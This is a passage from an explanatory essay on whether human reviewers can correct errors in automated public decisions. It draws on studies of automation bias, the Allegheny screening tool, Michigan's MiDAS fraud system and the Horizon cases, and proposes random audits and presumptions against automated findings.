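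The same reviewer leaves far fewer mistakes if she reviews only the claims that the software is most likely to get wrong. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 claims involve unusual circumstances, and these contain 1,000 of the software's 2,000 mistakes. If she reviews only those 5,000, catches half of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions, she removes 500 mistakes and adds 80. That leaves 1,580 mistakes, compared with 2,960 if she reviews all 100,000 claims, and she reads a twentieth as many files.

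The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. If all 100,000 decisions were refusals, the less careful reviewer would correct wrongful refusals for 1,000 tenants but approve 1,960 wrongful payments. That would do more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about twice as harmful as a wrongful payment.

Experiments suggest that human reviewers often fail to improve automated decisions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where it outperformed people.

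### When officials notice mistakes

Psychologists first described automation bias in cockpit crews. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) treats it as a shortcut in which people rely on the machine's display instead of looking for information themselves. It can lead them to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, or to act on a warning that other evidence contradicts. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst found in experiments.

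Green cites examples of people trusting automated advice too much and of people overriding it. Police officers in London who tested live facial recognition thought its matches were correct about three times as often as they were. American judges frequently disregard a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and so detain more people than the tool advises. From this and a larger body of experiments, Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them. The evidence about judges is harder to interpret because a judge may have lawful reasons for detention that the score does not measure, whereas a facial recognition match is either right or wrong.

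Poland is an extreme case of officials rarely overriding automated decisions. From 2014, its job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but according to official figures they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, found that clerks lacked the time to reconsider, feared trouble with their superiors, and thought the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

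Child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved very differently. They answer calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 that uses public records to estimate the risk to the children. Staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating families with the highest risk of having a child removed.

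A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with those the model should have produced, using data from 11,802 calls made before and after the tool's introduction. When the tool displayed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of the families whose risk it had understated, but only about 30 per cent of the others. Of the families they visited, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

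Staff were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 57 per cent of the families that the tool mistakenly flagged for investigation, compared with 66 per cent of all the families it flagged.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions to test which ones had helped. They think it mattered that staff heard the call, could open the original records, and had learned the job before the tool existed. New employees who have always worked with a score might do worse. The study also treats the repaired model's scores as correct, though that model can be wrong about a family.

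The Polish and American results are easier to reconcile if the main problem is reviewers' working conditions rather than a general tendency to defer to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for this tendency in the Netherlands. They gave 605 people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some read that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and two further experiments, with 904 and 1,345 participants, gave the same result. However, participants did not face the pressures officials can face at work, such as a heavy caseload or a manager who counts their overrides.

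Ms Laine's caseworker works under the same conditions as the Polish clerks. For her conditions to match the American ones, the city would have to give her information the software doesn't have, for example by having her telephone a tenant before she approves a refusal.

### When reviewers add their own bias

Even a reviewer with time and information may not remove discrimination. In their second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. A reviewer who behaves this way corrects the software's mistakes only when they don't match her prejudices.

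The third experiment tested civil servants and found no such pattern. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, training might help, but it is unclear how long that alertness would last after press coverage declined.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train two kinds of AI to grade applicants for jobs and loans. The "fair" kind ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" kind took them into account and favoured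 men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid participants according to how well the applicants they chose had performed.

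Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Even so, participants discriminated against women and Italians when they used the generic AI, whereas they slightly favoured women without AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because participants kept acting on their own preferences.

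Frequent overrides therefore do not show that an authority's staff are protecting people from biased advice. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the research, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason. They saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests above their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Public officials may feel more bound by the law than by their employer's interests, but Robodebt shows that they do not always act that way.

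### Recommendations that come with reasons

Participants in these experiments saw scores, grades or short predictions, but a language model can also draft the decision letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) considers how well this would suit overworked officials, who would receive a recommendation and presentable reasons for it. It cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get decent decisions at a tolerable cost.

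His defence is plausible for the income limit, where rereading the file adds almost nothing, but much less so for the hardship clause. An official who writes the decision without a draft has to think of a reason to refuse Ms Laine and may realise there isn't one, while an official given a fluent draft has to think of a reason to disagree with it. Better models will write fewer bad drafts, but the remaining bad ones will probably read as well as the good ones.

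The effort of disagreeing also affects whether reviewers correct errors. In a 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check suggestions from an AI. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Many offices create the same obstacle by letting staff approve a recommendation with one click but demanding a written explanation for an override. The city could instead have the caseworker note her own view of the hardship claim before the system displays its recommendation, so that she has to write something whether or not she agrees with it.

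A public office that mainly wants to look careful has little reason to go to this trouble, because even a judge's quick glance reassured participants in the 2026 fairness study.

### Michigan's fraud system

Reviewers can correct many of an automated system's errors and still leave disastrous results, as happened with MiDAS, the fraud detection system of Michigan's unemployment agency. From 2013, the agency used it to accuse people of fraud with no human involvement. One of its methods, as a federal appeals court described it in 2019, averaged earnings over three months, similar to Robodebt, which averaged them over a year.

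The system then sent the person an online questionnaire and recorded a finding of fraud if they did not answer within about ten days. The person owed the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state began to take money from their wages and tax refunds.

Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer had taken part. These figures can be read as showing that the reviewers were ineffective or very effective. If reviewers started with 1,000 accusations, of which 930 were false and 70 true, and kept all the true ones, they would have had to reject about 875 of the false ones, or 94 per cent, for only 44 per cent of the remainder to be false. They would then have let through 55 false accusations along with the 70 true ones.

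That calculation assumes that people and software handled similar cases, which may not be true. Even with reviewers that good, nearly half of the people accused would have been innocent, because the software made so many false accusations. In 2017 Michigan settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud. That promise alone would have been a questionable remedy, because the error rate was already high in cases that involved a person.

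An appeal is no substitute for a sound system. Aziz Huq argues that appeals mainly help the people best able to use them. This applies strongly in Michigan, where people had to know about the accusation in the first place, and then needed old payslips and the confidence to contradict an official letter. Green adds that the right to human review starts only after the harm, and a correction may come too late for someone who has already lost her wages.

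Appeals can still help people who did not appeal if the agency treats them as evidence of a wider problem. When a tribunal finds that averaging does not prove fraud, for example, the agency could find and reopen every other case that relied on averaging.

### Alternatives to checking every case

Green would shift much of the effort to before an authority uses the software. The authority would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human reviewers it relies on can do their job. It could use the software only after the public had been able to examine this justification and a democratic body had approved it.

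Ms Laine's city could measure *c* and *w* by planting 100 wrong refusals among several thousand old files, counting how many its caseworkers catch, and having senior staff examine the decisions the caseworkers overturn. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of harmless bags. The test has to continue after the launch, because people pay more attention when they know they are being tested than they do during routine work.

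Advance approval would probably have stopped MiDAS, because its averaging fails on any test file with irregular earnings. Approval offers less protection when the people giving it want the system for the wrong reasons. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, and a public hearing would have helped only if somebody had insisted on seeing the legal advice.

Much of what auditors need to examine is missing because nobody thought to write it down. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts long before the outcome is issued. They want authorities to keep records at each stage, from the decision to buy a system through its design and testing to its effects on people. They argue that explaining the model is not enough on its own, and often leaves the person affected to understand and challenge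 it.

In Ms Laine's case, the useful record would be the designer's instructions, which included the income table but omitted the hardship clause. An auditor with no knowledge of code could find the omission in an afternoon, but Ms Laine would have little chance of finding it. Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording and disclosing everything, because an authority can hide a fault in thousands of pages of records.

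Checking a random sample of claims would reveal errors that the records do not show. Suppose caseworkers decide 400 randomly chosen claims without seeing the software's decisions, and somebody then compares the two sets. If eight of the software's decisions were wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. At an hour per claim, this check would take 400 hours, whereas reviewing all 100,000 claims for six minutes each would take 10,000 hours.

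The checks can also reveal a pattern. Suppose again that all the software's mistakes affect the 4 per cent of claimants with irregular earnings. The sample would include about 16 of these people, and all eight or so mistakes would be among them. A caseworker who checked files one by one as they came in might take each mistake for an isolated slip. The city would have to draw extra files for very small groups, because the sample might include no one from a group of 100 claimants. The checkers would also have to talk to tenants, since rereading the form would not reveal the medicine.

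A random check helps most people only once the authority acts on the results. An authority can protect them sooner by presuming that an automated decision against someone may be wrong. In 2008, Citron proposed that agencies teach hearing officers that computers are fallible and require them to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's findings. Ranchordás would also require the authority to prove whatever its software flags.

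Since 2000, English criminal courts have generally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. The Horizon cases show the danger of this presumption. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices in cases that involved Horizon, a faulty accounting program, and the defendants had no access to the evidence that would have proved it was faulty.

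If Michigan had presumed that its software could be wrong, it would not have treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud. The agency would have had to ask the employer which weeks the person had worked. This would have protected people who never opened the letter and so could not have used a right to appeal. It would also have taken staff time and let some real fraud go unpunished, so a city might reserve the strictest version of this presumption for accusations and for decisions that could make someone lose their home.

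The presumption would help Ms Laine only if it covered what the software had left out. Her income is 1,560 euros, and the city could easily prove that. If the city also had to show that it had considered every ground on which she might qualify, it could not send the refusal until somebody had asked her about hardship.
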